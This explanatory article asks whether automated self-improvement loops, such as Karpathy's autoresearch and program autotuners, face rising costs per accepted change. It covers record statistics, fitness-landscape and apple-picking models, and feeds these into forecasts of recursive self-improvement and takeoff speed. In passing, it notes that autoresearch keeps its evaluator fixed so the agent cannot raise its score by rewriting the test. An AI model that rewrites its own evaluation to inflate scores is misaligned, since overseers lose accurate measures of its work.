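# Do automated self-improvement loops face rising costs per accepted change?

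## What is an automated improvement loop, and what does an accepted change cost?

An automated improvement loop repeatedly proposes a change to a program or a model, tests it, and keeps it if its measured score beats the best so far. A change that the loop keeps is an accepted change, and each proposed change together with its test is a trial. The proposer generates the changes, and may be random mutation, a statistical model or a language model. The evaluator scores them. Kahn (2026) notes in *The Karpathy Loop* that Google, Microsoft and other companies have used such loops for years under the name AutoML, mostly with random variation or evolutionary algorithms as the proposer. A growing number now use a language model instead, and many of these loops work on AI systems.

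### How the loop runs

A small public example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, released in March 2026. It improves the training of a small language model. Tan, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, describes its three files: a training script of about 630 lines, which an AI coding agent may edit freely; a fixed file that prepares the data; and a page of instructions, which a human writes. The fixed file also holds the evaluator, so the agent cannot raise its score by rewriting the test. One trial goes like this:

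1. The agent reads the current script, the instructions and the earlier results, and edits the script. It might change the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model) or the number of layers.
2. The edited script trains a model for five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).
3. The evaluator measures how many bits the trained model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text kept out of training. Fewer bits mean better prediction.
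4. If the figure is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. If the figure is no lower, or the script crashed, the agent restores the previous version.

The loop replaces the current program c with a candidate c′ when J(c′) < J(c) − ε, where J is the score and lower is better. The margin ε guards against accepting a candidate that scored better by luck. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, a tutorial, points out that autoresearch in effect sets ε to zero, so any measured improvement counts. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), which studies a similar loop, calls the result greedy hill-climbing, meaning that the loop discards a change that worsens the score now, even if it would have made a larger gain possible two steps later.

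### Fixed and improving proposers

As Kahn stresses, Karpathy's agent tunes a different and much smaller model, not itself. The language model writing the edits stays the same from the first edit to the seven-hundredth. Only the record of past trials that it reads changes, and a longer record does not necessarily help. *Rehearse* (2026) describes a "confidence cliff" in loops of this type: as successes accumulate, the agent's judgement about what to try next becomes more committed and less reliable.

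Other loops change the proposer itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes systems that improve an artifact, such as a training script, from systems that improve an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, parameters and workflow around its language model. *Rehearse* adds a stronger kind, in which the agent fine-tunes its own model or rewrites its own source code. While a change accepted with a fixed proposer only raises the score, one that improves the proposer may also reduce the resources needed to find the next accepted change.

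That possibility makes cost curves important for forecasts of takeoff speed, which is how fast AI capabilities would grow once AI systems did most AI research. If each gain costs more than the last, progress on a constant budget slows down. But better AI could increase that budget by supplying more research effort, and Forethought, a research organisation, argues that such feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. A forecast therefore needs separate figures for the cost of a change, the size of its gain, and the growth in research effort, because costs can rise while progress speeds up. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists autoresearch among the anecdotes relevant to how much agents can accelerate AI research. In a later analysis, METR (2026) cautions that agents may find good solutions to "toy" problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms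 at the frontier. This caution applies to most of these small loops.

### What goes into the cost

The cost of an accepted change is everything spent since the previous one, including on failures. If 34 trials fail and the next succeeds, the cost of that change includes all 35 trials, not just the five-minute test that succeeded. It covers proposing changes (tokens for a language model, wages for a person), the computation for the tests, and the time people spend reviewing the result.

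Leaving out failed attempts can make the cost of an accepted change look much too low. nanochat is Karpathy's project for training a small language model quickly, and the main change in the 3 March 2026 entry on its public *Leaderboard* was a new training dataset, ClimbMix. It cut training time from about 2.76 hours to 2.02, with "clear and immediate gains". Karpathy had already tried to replace the dataset many times, always with a negative result, and another contributor first found that ClimbMix worked. The cost of the successful swap includes Karpathy's failed attempts and the other contributor's work.

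In loops that train models, tests usually account for most of the cost. SkyPilot, an open-source tool for running jobs on rented computers, reported that an autoresearch session on 16 GPUs cost about $9 for the language model's tokens and about $260 for the GPUs. Cheaper tests make up a smaller share of the cost. *Local-First RSI* (2026) describes a loop that rewrites a prompt on a single consumer computer (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Ten rounds take 10 calls to the proposer and 660 calls to the component under test. Deciding whether to keep or discard a rewrite uses no tokens, since the loop simply compares averages.

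The cost of human review is harder to estimate. nanochat's maintainers weigh a faster time against the bulk and obscurity of the new code, and they accept a change only if it also works for models of other sizes. The figures below exclude the labour of reviewing changes, writing the instructions and building the evaluator.

### Karpathy's run in numbers

In early March 2026 Karpathy let a private version of autoresearch tune a 12-layer model for about two days. VentureBeat reports roughly 700 trials and roughly 20 improvements that added up and carried over to larger models. Karpathy then applied the improvements together to a 24-layer model. The time eight H100 GPUs needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11 per cent.

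The loop kept 20 changes from 700 trials, or one for every 35 trials. At five minutes per trial, each kept change would take about 2.9 hours of test time. That time estimate is rough, because 700 five-minute trials would take 58 hours, which is more than two days. Either some trials overlapped or the private version ran shorter ones.

The count of 20 may also understate how many changes the loop accepted. Tan reproduces Karpathy's description of a run on the full nanochat code, with eight GPUs, that had kept 29 changes after 276 trials. If that was an early stage of the same run, the loop accepted well over 20 changes, and the 20 are those that carried over to a larger model. The loop would then have needed fewer than 35 trials per accepted change, and 35 would be closer to the number of trials per change that carried over.

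The evidence for the combined improvement is stronger than the evidence for any single change. Training is slightly random, and when Karpathy repeated the previous record run seven times, three models fell below the GPT-2 threshold they were supposed to beat. After the agent's changes, five repeated runs averaged 0.2690, comfortably above the threshold of 0.2565. That test also differs from the one the loop had used 700 times, which partly addresses users' concern, reported by VentureBeat, that so many trials would "spoil" the validation text because the agent would fit its quirks. Neither result shows that each of the 20 changes helps when retested.

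### Choosing a unit

The figure of 35 trials per change doesn't measure how much each change is worth. The ClimbMix swap counts as one change, but it cut training time by about 27 per cent, more than twice as much as the agent's 20 changes combined. Counts are even less useful for comparing projects. Willison (2026) describes a run in which Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the company's template software. The run produced 93 commits (saved code changes) from around 120 trials, or 1.3 trials per commit. That ratio alone doesn't show that Liquid was easier to improve, because a loop that saves many tiny edits will have fewer trials per change than one that saves a few large ones.

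Cost per unit of gain avoids this, but there is more than one such unit. Suppose a program takes 100 minutes to run, and each accepted change takes 35 trials and cuts the running time by 5 per cent. The cost per change and the cost per one per cent cut are both constant. But the first change saves 5 minutes and the fifteenth only 2.4, so the cost per minute saved has doubled. Suppose instead that later changes take 70 trials each but cut the time by 15 per cent. The cost per change has then doubled, while the cost per one per cent has fallen by a third. Whether either loop has rising costs therefore depends on the unit.

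For questions about AI progress, percentages are usually the better choice, because they compound. Twenty successive cuts of 5 per cent leave 36 per cent of the original time, since each cut applies to what the last one left. For Karpathy's run, ln(2.02/1.80) is 0.115, which corresponds to about eleven and a half successive cuts of 1 per cent. Each of those took about 61 trials, or five hours of test time. Six rounds of the same size would halve the training time, and would take about 4,200 trials if the number of trials per 1 per cent cut stayed constant. "Faster" is ambiguous, because it can describe a cut in time or a rise in speed. The difference is small for an 11 per cent cut in time, which is a 12 per cent rise in speed. But a 53 per cent cut in time more than doubles the speed, while a 53 per cent rise in speed cuts the time by only 35 per cent.

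Measured spending also depends on the unit. With 16 GPUs, SkyPilot's agent reached its best score in about 8 hours, against an estimated 72 hours for one GPU. The parallel search took a ninth of the time but used nearly twice as many GPU-hours, 128 against 72. Counting trials is no more reliable, because the compute used per trial varies. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours on 10,000 runs, so an average run used some 17 times as much GPU time as one of Karpathy's five-minute trials. The choice of unit does not always change the result, though. In another Prime Intellect comparison, which gave every model equal budgets of time, trials or output tokens, the same two models, Anthropic's Fable and Opus 5, led on all three.

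### Why the average hides the trend

Marginal cost is the spending needed for the next accepted change, or for the next fixed unit of gain. If C(n) is the total spent up to the nth accepted change, the average cost is C(n)/n and the marginal cost of the nth change is C(n) − C(n−1). Only the marginal cost can show whether improvement is getting harder.

Karpathy's average of 35 trials per accepted change fits very different histories. The 20 changes might have arrived evenly, one every 35 trials. If the number of trials per change grew by a constant amount each time, the first change took about 3 trials and the twentieth about 67. If it grew by 25 per cent each time, the first took about 2 trials and the twentieth about 142. All three patterns add up to 700 trials, but if they continued, the twenty-first change would take 35, 70 and 177 trials respectively.

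The average cost per accepted change can fall while the marginal cost rises. If a loop costs $500 to set up and its first four accepted changes cost $10, $20, $30 and $40, the marginal cost quadruples. The average, including set-up, falls from $510 after the first change to $150 after the fourth.

The nine runs in *Local-First RSI* took 413 minutes and kept 20 changes, an average of about 21 minutes per kept change. But on a single component, the loop reached its ceiling within three kept changes. The ceiling is the best score that prompt changes could give, so the 21-minute average would not have been a reliable estimate for a fourth change.

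Totals from Karpathy's shorter sessions do not settle the question either. Tan reproduces a chart with 15 kept changes in 83 trials, and *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports 23 kept, 102 discarded and one crash in an overnight session of 126. Both come to about 5.5 trials per kept change, far below 35. The gap could reflect a steep rise in the trials needed per change, or differences in the sessions' code and starting points. The agent also began the 126-trial session by applying wins from an earlier one, and the count leaves out the trials spent finding them.

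A trend within one run is more informative, and SkyPilot reports one. Its agent submitted about 910 trials, of which about 700 gave valid results, and the score fell from 1.003 bits per byte to 0.974. The whole session cost about $270, or 30 cents a trial, which allows a rough price for each phase:

| Phase of the search | Trials | Fall in bits per byte | Trials per 0.001 | Cost per 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
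| Training settings | 200 | 0.022 | 9 | $3 |
| Model shape | 220 | 0.004 | 55 | $16 |
| Fine-tuning the wider model | 140 | 0.002 | 70 | $21 |
| Optimizer settings | 140 | 0.001 | 140 | $41 |
| Combinations | 210 | under 0.0001 | over 2,000 | over $600 |

The session averaged about $9 per 0.001 of improvement. By the fourth phase the marginal cost was more than four times that, and in the fifth the agent spent about $60 for almost no improvement.

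The later rows are less exact than the first. Scores are rounded to three decimals, so a listed fall of 0.001 could actually be half that or nearly twice that. The hardware also varied. The agent found that identical scripts scored about 0.005 lower on H200 GPUs than on H100s, because the faster H200s fit more training into five minutes. The score that closed the third phase came from an H200. If the one before it came from an H100, the hardware's effect on the score was larger than the phase's whole gain, and the cost of improvement rose faster than the table shows.

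The cost also did not rise smoothly from one change to the next. The best find of the fourth phase, a single optimizer setting worth about 0.001, came from one batch of ten GPUs testing five values. Most of the cost came from earlier trials that had led nowhere. SkyPilot attributes the final flattening to the easy gains having run out, and expects further gains to need new architectural ideas or longer training runs. The five-minute limit was part of the obstacle, since deeper models either crashed or could not train for enough steps to show a benefit.

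## Why should each further improvement cost more than the last?

In SkyPilot's session, the cost of lowering the score by 0.001 rose from $3 to $41 over four phases. Probability theory predicts some rise even for a loop that picks candidates at random and never runs out of them, because each success leaves a better score for the next candidate to beat. Models of more realistic searches give further reasons to expect rising costs.

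### Independent draws

Suppose that each trial's score is an independent random draw from one fixed distribution, and that a change is accepted only if its score beats all earlier ones. Statisticians call such a score a record. Trial n sets a record with probability 1/n, because each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best. The chance of success is therefore one in 10 on the tenth trial and one in 700 on the 700th. Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2017) point out in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* that this holds for any continuous distribution, so the number of records doesn't depend on whether good candidates are common or rare.

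The expected number of records in n trials is the sum of the probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58. This gives about 2.9 records in 10 trials, 5.2 in 100 and 7.5 in 1,000, so each tenfold increase in trials adds only about 2.3 records.

After n trials, the chance that no new record appears by trial m is n/m, because the best of all m draws must then be among the first n. That chance is one half when m is 2n, so the median wait for the next record equals the number of trials already made. After 700 trials, there is an even chance that the next record takes more than 700 further trials, and a one in ten chance that it takes more than 6,300. Very long waits are common enough to make the mean wait infinite (Wergen, 2012, *Records in stochastic processes*), so an average over a few runs would mostly reflect the longest wait.

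For 700 trials, the formula predicts about 7 records, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Autoresearch kept about 20 changes, more than five standard deviations above that. The real discrepancy is larger, because the formula counts the first draw as a record and treats it as an ordinary draw, but Karpathy's run started from a program he had already tuned by hand. If that tuning was equivalent to 100 random trials, the next 700 would yield only ln(800/100), or about 2 records.

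One explanation is that the agent built on its earlier gains, so later candidates came from a better distribution than earlier ones. Wergen's review covers distributions that shift upwards by a fixed amount with every trial. The probability of a record then levels off at a constant. By the review's formula for the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, a shift of just under 2 per cent of a standard deviation per trial is enough to produce 20 accepted changes in 700 trials. Over the whole run the shift adds up to about 13 standard deviations, so almost any late candidate would beat almost any early one. That is plausible for such a loop, since most small edits to a good script leave it nearly as good.

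The other explanation is that the loop accepted noise. If the loop compares each new score with a stored best score, the 1/n rule still applies because luck is part of every score, and 700 edits with no real effect would produce only about six false improvements. But a loop that restarts with a freshly measured baseline discards its luckiest scores, so five sessions of 140 useless edits each would produce about 23. Noise can't explain everything in Karpathy's run, though, since the combined gain held up when retested.

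Noise also has a limited effect on the number of records in a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random step. That number grows as the square root of the number of steps, much faster than ln n. *Record-breaking statistics for random walks in the presence of measurement error* (2013) finds that error and noise multiply the count by a constant but do not change the square-root growth.

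### How the tail sets the size of each gain

The 1/n rule predicts how many trials an accepted change takes, but not how much the change is worth. Its worth depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very good candidates become rare. The growth rates below match those that *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) takes from economist Samuel Kortum's 1997 model of research.

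| Tail | Example | Average gain per record | Best score after n trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Half of the remaining gap, so gains shrink | Gap to the ceiling is about 1/n |
| Exponential | Each extra point makes a score 2.7 times rarer | One point, so gains stay steady | Grows as ln n |
| Heavy | Doubling a score makes it 8 times rarer | 50 per cent of the current best, so gains grow | Grows as the cube root of n |

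Even with a heavy tail, each further gain of a given percentage takes more trials than the last. In the table's example, doubling the best score takes eight times as many trials in total, and the next doubling takes eight times as many again. In all three cases, the number of extra trials needed for the next improvement is proportional to the number already made. The cases differ only in whether that improvement is a fixed percentage of the remaining gap, a fixed number of points or a fixed percentage of the score. If the tail is so heavy that the distribution has no finite mean, however, each extra point takes fewer trials than the last.

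The type of tail also depends on the unit of measurement. If running times are spread evenly between zero and one minute, their distribution is bounded, but the corresponding speeds have a heavy tail, since doubling a speed threshold halves the share of programs that exceed it. The same series of improvements will therefore show shrinking gains when reported as times and growing gains when reported as speeds.

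*Rounding Effects in Record Statistics* (2012) shows that if scores have an upper limit and the evaluator rounds them, the total number of records (new best scores) is finite. Once the best score rounds to the upper limit, no candidate can register as an improvement, so the cost of another accepted change is infinite.

### Searches that build on earlier gains

Biologists have a long-standing theory of search that starts from the current best. They picture each possible genome as a point on a landscape whose height is the organism's fitness, and evolution as an uphill walk by single mutations. In the NK model of the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, a design has N parts, and the contribution of each part depends on its own state and on the states of K others. Fitness is the average contribution:

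W = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

With K = 0, the parts don't interact and the landscape has a single peak, but each improvement still takes more trials on average than the last. Suppose a program has 20 on/off settings, all of them wrong, and the proposer flips one at random in each trial. The first flip always helps. Once ten settings are right, only half of the flips help, and the last wrong setting takes 20 trials on average to find. Fixing all 20 takes about 72 trials on average.

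With K = N − 1, every part affects every other. Changing one part randomly redraws every part's contribution, so a neighbouring design's fitness is independent of the current one's. If 40 per cent of candidates beat the current version, the next accepted change will on average rank halfway up that group, leaving 20 per cent that are better still. The wait for the next improvement therefore roughly doubles with each step. If a program starts out so poor that nearly all of its 1,000 possible single edits would help, only about one would still help after ten halvings. The search soon stops at a local peak, a design that no single change improves, even though higher peaks exist elsewhere. Greedy loops such as autoresearch can get stuck in the same way.

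Most real landscapes probably lie between these extremes. *Length of adaptive walk on uncorrelated and correlated fitness landscapes* (2014) finds that walks last longer when they start from low fitness or when neighbouring designs have similar fitness. A self-improvement loop should therefore accept many changes to a badly tuned program whose settings barely interact, but perhaps only a few to a well-tuned program whose settings are tightly linked.

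The tail of the fitness distribution affects the size of gains on these landscapes too. Seetharaman and Jain (2013), in *Adaptive walks and distribution of beneficial fitness effects*, derived the gain at each uphill step and checked the results by simulation. Gains shrink with a bounded tail, stay constant with an exponential one and grow with a heavy one, whether or not neighbouring designs have similar fitness. In their formulas, each gain is a third of the previous one when fitness is spread evenly, and twice the previous one with a tail in which twice the fitness is four times rarer. Both patterns hold only for the early steps, while the nearest peak is still far off. Experiments on microbes have found all three kinds of tail, so there is no general reason to expect a particular one in software.

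### Interdependent parts

A model from the study of manufacturing describes the role of interdependence more precisely. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) treats a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Each innovation attempt picks one component at random, redraws its cost and the costs of the d − 1 others that depend on it, and keeps the new costs only if their total is lower. The chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c to the power γ, so γ measures how rare low costs are.

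Take the simplest case, where components are independent (d = 1) and new costs spread evenly between 0 and 1 (γ = 1). A component that costs c improves with probability c, and a successful draw costs c/2 on average. Each success thus halves the cost and also halves the chance of the next success. The result is a power law, in which total cost falls as 1/t after t attempts. If three components change together, all three new costs have to be low at once, so the chance of success shrinks much faster as the technology improves. In general, cost falls as t to the power −1/(γd), and halving it multiplies the number of attempts by 2 to the power γd:

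| Components that change together (γ = 1) | Cut in cost from doubling the attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 29% | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many |
| 4 | 16% | 16 times as many |

The exponent doesn't depend on the number of components, so in the long run a large program is no harder to improve than a small one with the same degree of interdependence, though it takes longer to reach the power law.

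The row for three components resembles the pattern in many real industries, where costs fall by about 20 per cent each time cumulative production doubles. This supports the model only weakly, because production is a stand-in for the number of attempts, and McNerney and colleagues concede that γ is hard to measure independently.

When components differ, the one that improves most slowly determines the long-run rate of improvement. In a simulated seven-component design with a single bottleneck, the cost stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped sharply whenever an attempt happened to improve the bottleneck. So a long plateau in a best-so-far curve, which plots the best score against trials or spending, doesn't prove that a loop has reached its ceiling, and one sudden drop doesn't prove that improvement has become cheaper.

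The model leaves out intelligence, as McNerney and colleagues acknowledge. It makes each attempt without using the results of earlier ones and keeps the dependencies between parts fixed, whereas a good designer learns from past trials and can redesign the system so that its parts interact less. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) points out that search models of this type explain why performance over repeated attempts follows a power law, but not why those attempts fall into two groups whose results diverge.

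Cunningham points out that if search were purely random, a caveman would be as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer, the design behind most language models. When every result is an independent draw, intelligence helps only with remembering what has failed. But if results follow a hidden pattern, a proposer that grasps it can predict which untested candidates will do well. Cunningham puts the optimisation of algorithms in this second group. The random-search models therefore probably overstate how fast costs rise for a capable language model.

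### The apple-picking model

A person and an AI agent may also differ in which improvements they can find at all. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the two to a person and a robot picking apples from one tree. Each apple is a possible improvement, and its height represents how hard it is for the agent. The person can reach the whole tree, while the robot is cheaper to run but reaches only the lower part. If λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, then

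share remaining = λ·e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)·e^(−hH)

Here H and A are the amounts spent on the human and the agent, and h and a are the rates at which they find unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only the human can pick. Spending on the agent alone leaves at least a fraction 1 − λ of the apples on the tree, however large the budget.

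Suppose the agent can reach half of the apples (λ = 0.5), and that the finding rates per $1,000 are 1 for the agent and 0.1 for the human. Starting from a full tree, each would pick the following shares alone:

| Spending | Picked by agent | Agent's gain from the last $1,000 | Picked by human |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 31.6% | 31.6 points | 9.5% |
| $2,000 | 43.2% | 11.6 points | 18.1% |
| $3,000 | 47.5% | 4.3 points | 25.9% |
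| $4,000 | 49.1% | 1.6 points | 33.0% |
| $7,000 | 50.0% | under 0.1 points | 50.3% |

The human overtakes the agent at about $6,900. But someone who can employ both should switch much earlier, at the point where the next dollar buys as much from the human as from the agent. Setting the two marginal returns equal gives

spending on the agent before the switch = (1/a) · ln[λ(a − h) / ((1 − λ)h)]

With these numbers, spending should switch from the agent to the human at ln 9 thousand dollars, or about $2,200. Any budget up to that amount should all go to the agent, and any money beyond it should go to the human. By the switch, the agent has picked 44 per cent of the apples. A human alone would have needed about $5,900 to pick as many, so the agent has saved about $3,700. Spending a second $2,200 on the same agent would add only 5 percentage points. Cunningham and Shetty therefore argue that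 one agent run can equal a week of human labour without two runs equalling two weeks.

Making the agent cheaper has a very different effect from extending its reach. If its finding rate doubles, the switch comes at about $1,500, when the agent has still picked only 47 per cent of the apples. If its reach rises from 0.5 to 0.9 instead, the switch comes at about $4,400, when the agent has picked 89 per cent.

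How much an agent can improve a program also depends on who has already optimised it. If only people have, the agent finds fewer improvements at first than it would on an untouched program, but the final result is better because people have already made some of the harder improvements. An agent that follows another agent with the same abilities finds little to improve. Based on a loose reading of the evidence in March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents were worth about a week of professional work on frontier optimisation problems in one passage, and around a month in another.

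Standard models of AI-assisted research predict a lasting acceleration when AI improves. The apple-picking model instead predicts a jump with each new generation of agents, followed by a return to the human pace. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother, partly because companies release new AI models often.

They also sketch a version in which harvested apples extend the reach of the next generation. Progress continues without human labour if the density of apples just above the agent's current reach, multiplied by the reach that each apple adds, exceeds 1. If extending the reach by one point exposes 0.8 points of new apples, and each point of apples extends the next reach by 1.5 points, the product is 1.2 and each step is larger than the last. If apples are sparser in the new stretch of tree, so that one point of reach exposes only 0.5 points of apples, the product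 is 0.75 and progress dies out.

### Objections to the apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty raise several objections to their own model. Human discoveries can create new openings for agents, which the static model rules out. If a person invents a new optimizer, for instance, an agent can then tune its settings. The best policy would then be to alternate between humans and agents rather than switch to humans permanently. The model also assumes that finding one improvement gives no clue to where the next one is, and it leaves out people who work with AI assistance.

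Another omission is the scarce computation that experiments need. In METR's later test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, experiments made up around 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most agent runs. An agent may therefore be expensive to use even if its tokens are cheap.

A more basic problem is that the model defines a low apple as one the agent can pick. No one can measure the agent's reach before its progress flattens, and some value of λ will fit almost any flattening curve, so it is easier to use the model to explain a plateau than to predict one.

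The sharp limit on reach may also be wrong. In the worked example, doubling the agent's spending from $1,000 to $2,000 adds 11.6 points, the next doubling adds 5.9 and the one after that 0.9. METR saw some agent curves rise quickly and then flatten, as the model predicts. But for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gains continued roughly in proportion to the logarithm of spending, into the thousands of dollars. That means roughly equal gains from each doubling, which would fit either independent draws from an exponential tail or an agent whose finding rate declines gradually with height. In both cases the marginal cost rises, but spending more never becomes pointless.

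The switch back to humans depends on agents' returns diminishing faster than people's, and METR expects that at some point they no longer will. The human and agent curves would then no longer have to cross, and there would be no reason in the model to return to human labour.

### What would keep costs flat

Each of these models assumes that the supply of possible changes, the proposer's skill or the cost of a test stays constant. Marginal cost could stay level if one of these improved fast enough.

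New kinds of change increase the number of possible improvements. Cunningham describes work by the economists Martin Weitzman and Charles Jones that treats ideas as combinations of ingredients. Twenty ingredients allow about a million combinations, and a twenty-first doubles the number. If the quality of combinations has an exponential tail, each doubling raises the quality of the best one by the same amount. But a loop would have to run twice as many tests to find it by brute force, and in Weitzman's model testing becomes the bottleneck. New ingredients keep costs flat only if they raise the quality of the typical candidate, as in the model with an upward shift, or if the proposer can tell which combinations are worth testing.

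A better proposer reduces the number of trials needed for every later change, but a single improvement doesn't stop that number from rising. Where the share of useful candidates halves with each success, the proposer has to double its success rate each time to keep the number of trials constant, and no success rate can exceed 100 per cent. Memory alone can sometimes prevent the rise. In the example with 20 wrong settings, a proposer that never retries a setting it has fixed needs one trial per accepted change, or 20 in total instead of 72.

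More varied proposals also help, but how much depends on the tail of the score distribution. *Records in a changing world* analyses distributions that widen steadily over time. If scores are spread evenly up to a limit that keeps rising, the number of records grows as the square root of the number of trials instead of the logarithm. The wait for each new record then grows by a roughly constant amount instead of multiplying. With heavy tails, the number of records still grows logarithmically, only faster by a constant factor.

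Cheaper tests can offset the growth in cost, though they don't reduce the number of trials needed. Wergen describes a 1975 model that explains why sports records keep falling. If the number of athletes grows exponentially, the chance of a new record each year settles at a constant. The same argument applies to a loop whose tests halve in price every year. On a fixed annual budget, the number of trials it runs doubles every year. About half of all trials so far are then from the latest year, so that year has about an even chance of producing the best result. The loop therefore finds a new best about every two years, at a constant cost. If the price of a test stays the same and the budget doubles every year instead, new bests arrive just as often, but the cost of each one doubles every year.

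## What has happened to costs in program autotuning?

Program autotuning is a good place to check these models against data because each trial takes seconds, the score is a running time, and researchers have published many best-so-far curves. An autotuner searches for the settings that make a program run fastest on a given processor or GPU. It usually tunes kernels, which are short routines that perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices.

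The simplest way to multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices is with three nested loops. A faster version splits the matrices into tiles that fit in the chip's fastest memory. The tile size, the order of the loops and the number of threads can all vary. Every version computes the same result, but their speeds differ greatly. *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) reports that a single GPU operation can have billions of versions, and that compiling and running one takes a few seconds. At three seconds each, a billion trials would take about 95 years.

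### From ATLAS to Ansor

ATLAS, a library for linear algebra, and FFTW, a library for Fourier transforms, already used autotuning around 2000. Both treated the hardware as a black box: they timed alternative versions of the code and kept the fastest. OpenTuner, a general framework from 2014, combined several search strategies and gave more trials to whichever worked best, but users still had to define the settings. AutoTVM, from Chen and Zheng's team, added a statistical model that predicts a version's speed, so only promising versions need testing on the hardware.

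*Ansor* (2020) describes a tuner that constructs its own search space instead of using hand-written templates. When its developers restricted it to roughly the options in existing templates, the final speed of the programs it produced fell further than when they removed any other component. This suggests that the limit on the older tuners' results came partly from the kinds of change they allowed, not only from the hardware.

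### How quickly the curves flatten

Tuners usually stop finding faster programs after testing a tiny share of the possible versions. In *Ansor*'s comparison, each tuner had up to 1,000 trials per kernel, typically enough for the search to converge. For an operation with a billion possible versions, 1,000 trials would cover one in a million.

A tuner's curve can flatten before the tuner has found the fastest possible version. With the same number of trials, Ansor's programs ran up to 22.5 times as fast as the earlier tuners' programs, mostly because the best programs lay outside the earlier tuners' search spaces.

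However, costs need not rise from the first trial. *BaCO* (2022) presents a tuner that fits a statistical model to its past trials and uses that model to choose the next trial. The table gives average speeds on seven kernels, relative to settings that human experts chose. Full budgets were 60 to 120 trials.

| Tuner | A third of the budget | Two thirds | Full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaCO | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
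| ATF, which uses OpenTuner | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Random search | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

BaCO's programs reached 61 per cent of their final speed in the first third of its trials. They became 49 per cent faster in the second third and only 9 per cent faster in the last. On a GPU matrix multiplication kernel, BaCO reached 28 per cent of expert speed in the first 40 trials, tripled that in the next 40 and added a quarter in the last 40. A model-based tuner needs some data before its predictions help, so its largest gains can come in the middle of a run. BaCO's average over all its benchmarks keeps climbing for longer, from 0.76 to 1.41 times expert speed, but much of that rise comes from a single kernel that ended at almost nine times expert speed.

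A better search method mostly produces gains sooner. *Analyzing Search Techniques for Autotuning Image-based GPU Kernels* (2022) compared five methods on three kernels and three GPUs, using about three million samples. With budgets of 25 to 100 samples, the best methods generally found programs that ran 10 to 40 per cent faster than those found by random search. With 200 to 400 samples, the advantage shrank to 3 to 14 per cent as random search began to catch up. BaCO kept a much larger lead over random search, but some of its search spaces had over a hundred billion configurations, and 120 random trials cover almost none of a space that large.

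People who tune programs now use this flattening to decide how many trials to run. *EdgeKernelBench* (2026) ran MetaSchedule, a successor to Ansor, for 1,000 trials per kernel on CPUs and 1,500 on GPUs, then used the curves to set the number of trials for later runs.

### The hardware ceiling

In autotuning, unlike in most other searches, engineers can calculate a ceiling on performance in advance. The roofline model derives it from a chip's peak arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chip can move data to and from main memory.

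shortest possible time = max(operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Suppose a kernel performs 10 billion operations and moves 400 million bytes, on a chip that can do 100 trillion operations and move 2 trillion bytes per second. The arithmetic takes at least 0.1 milliseconds and the data movement at least 0.2 milliseconds, so no version can finish in under 0.2 milliseconds. A version that takes 0.4 milliseconds runs at 50 per cent of the maximum speed, so it can at most double in speed. A version already at 90 per cent of the maximum can get at most 11 per cent faster.

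Tuning already has little room left to speed up attention, the central operation in most language models. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that tuned attention kernels for NVIDIA's B200 GPU and reached 1,668 trillion operations per second. That is 74 per cent of the chip's peak, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as 2,250 trillion, so further tuning could make the kernel at most 35 per cent faster. The achievable gain is probably smaller, because calculating exponentials and moving data within the chip also slow attention, and the peak figure doesn't include either.

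Typical kernels have more room for improvement. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) estimated speed limits for 59 kernel problems. Their agents' fastest kernels averaged 3.91 times the speed of PyTorch, a standard AI software library, against an estimated limit of 7.46 times, so speed could still nearly double.

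The ceiling applies only to one way of doing the computation. The first FlashAttention kernel raised it by not writing a large intermediate matrix to main memory, which reduced the bytes moved. Less precise arithmetic raises the peak rate. A loop that can change the algorithm or the number format therefore has more room to improve than one that only adjusts tile sizes. However, some kernels may never reach the calculated ceiling, because Hari's team assumed perfect use of on-chip memory.

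### What has made trials cheaper

Learned cost models have reduced the number of hardware tests. Ansor first measures a batch of programs and trains a small model to predict speed from features such as memory accesses. An evolutionary search then uses the model to compare tens of thousands of programs in seconds. Ansor measures only the most promising ones, adds the results to its data and retrains the model.

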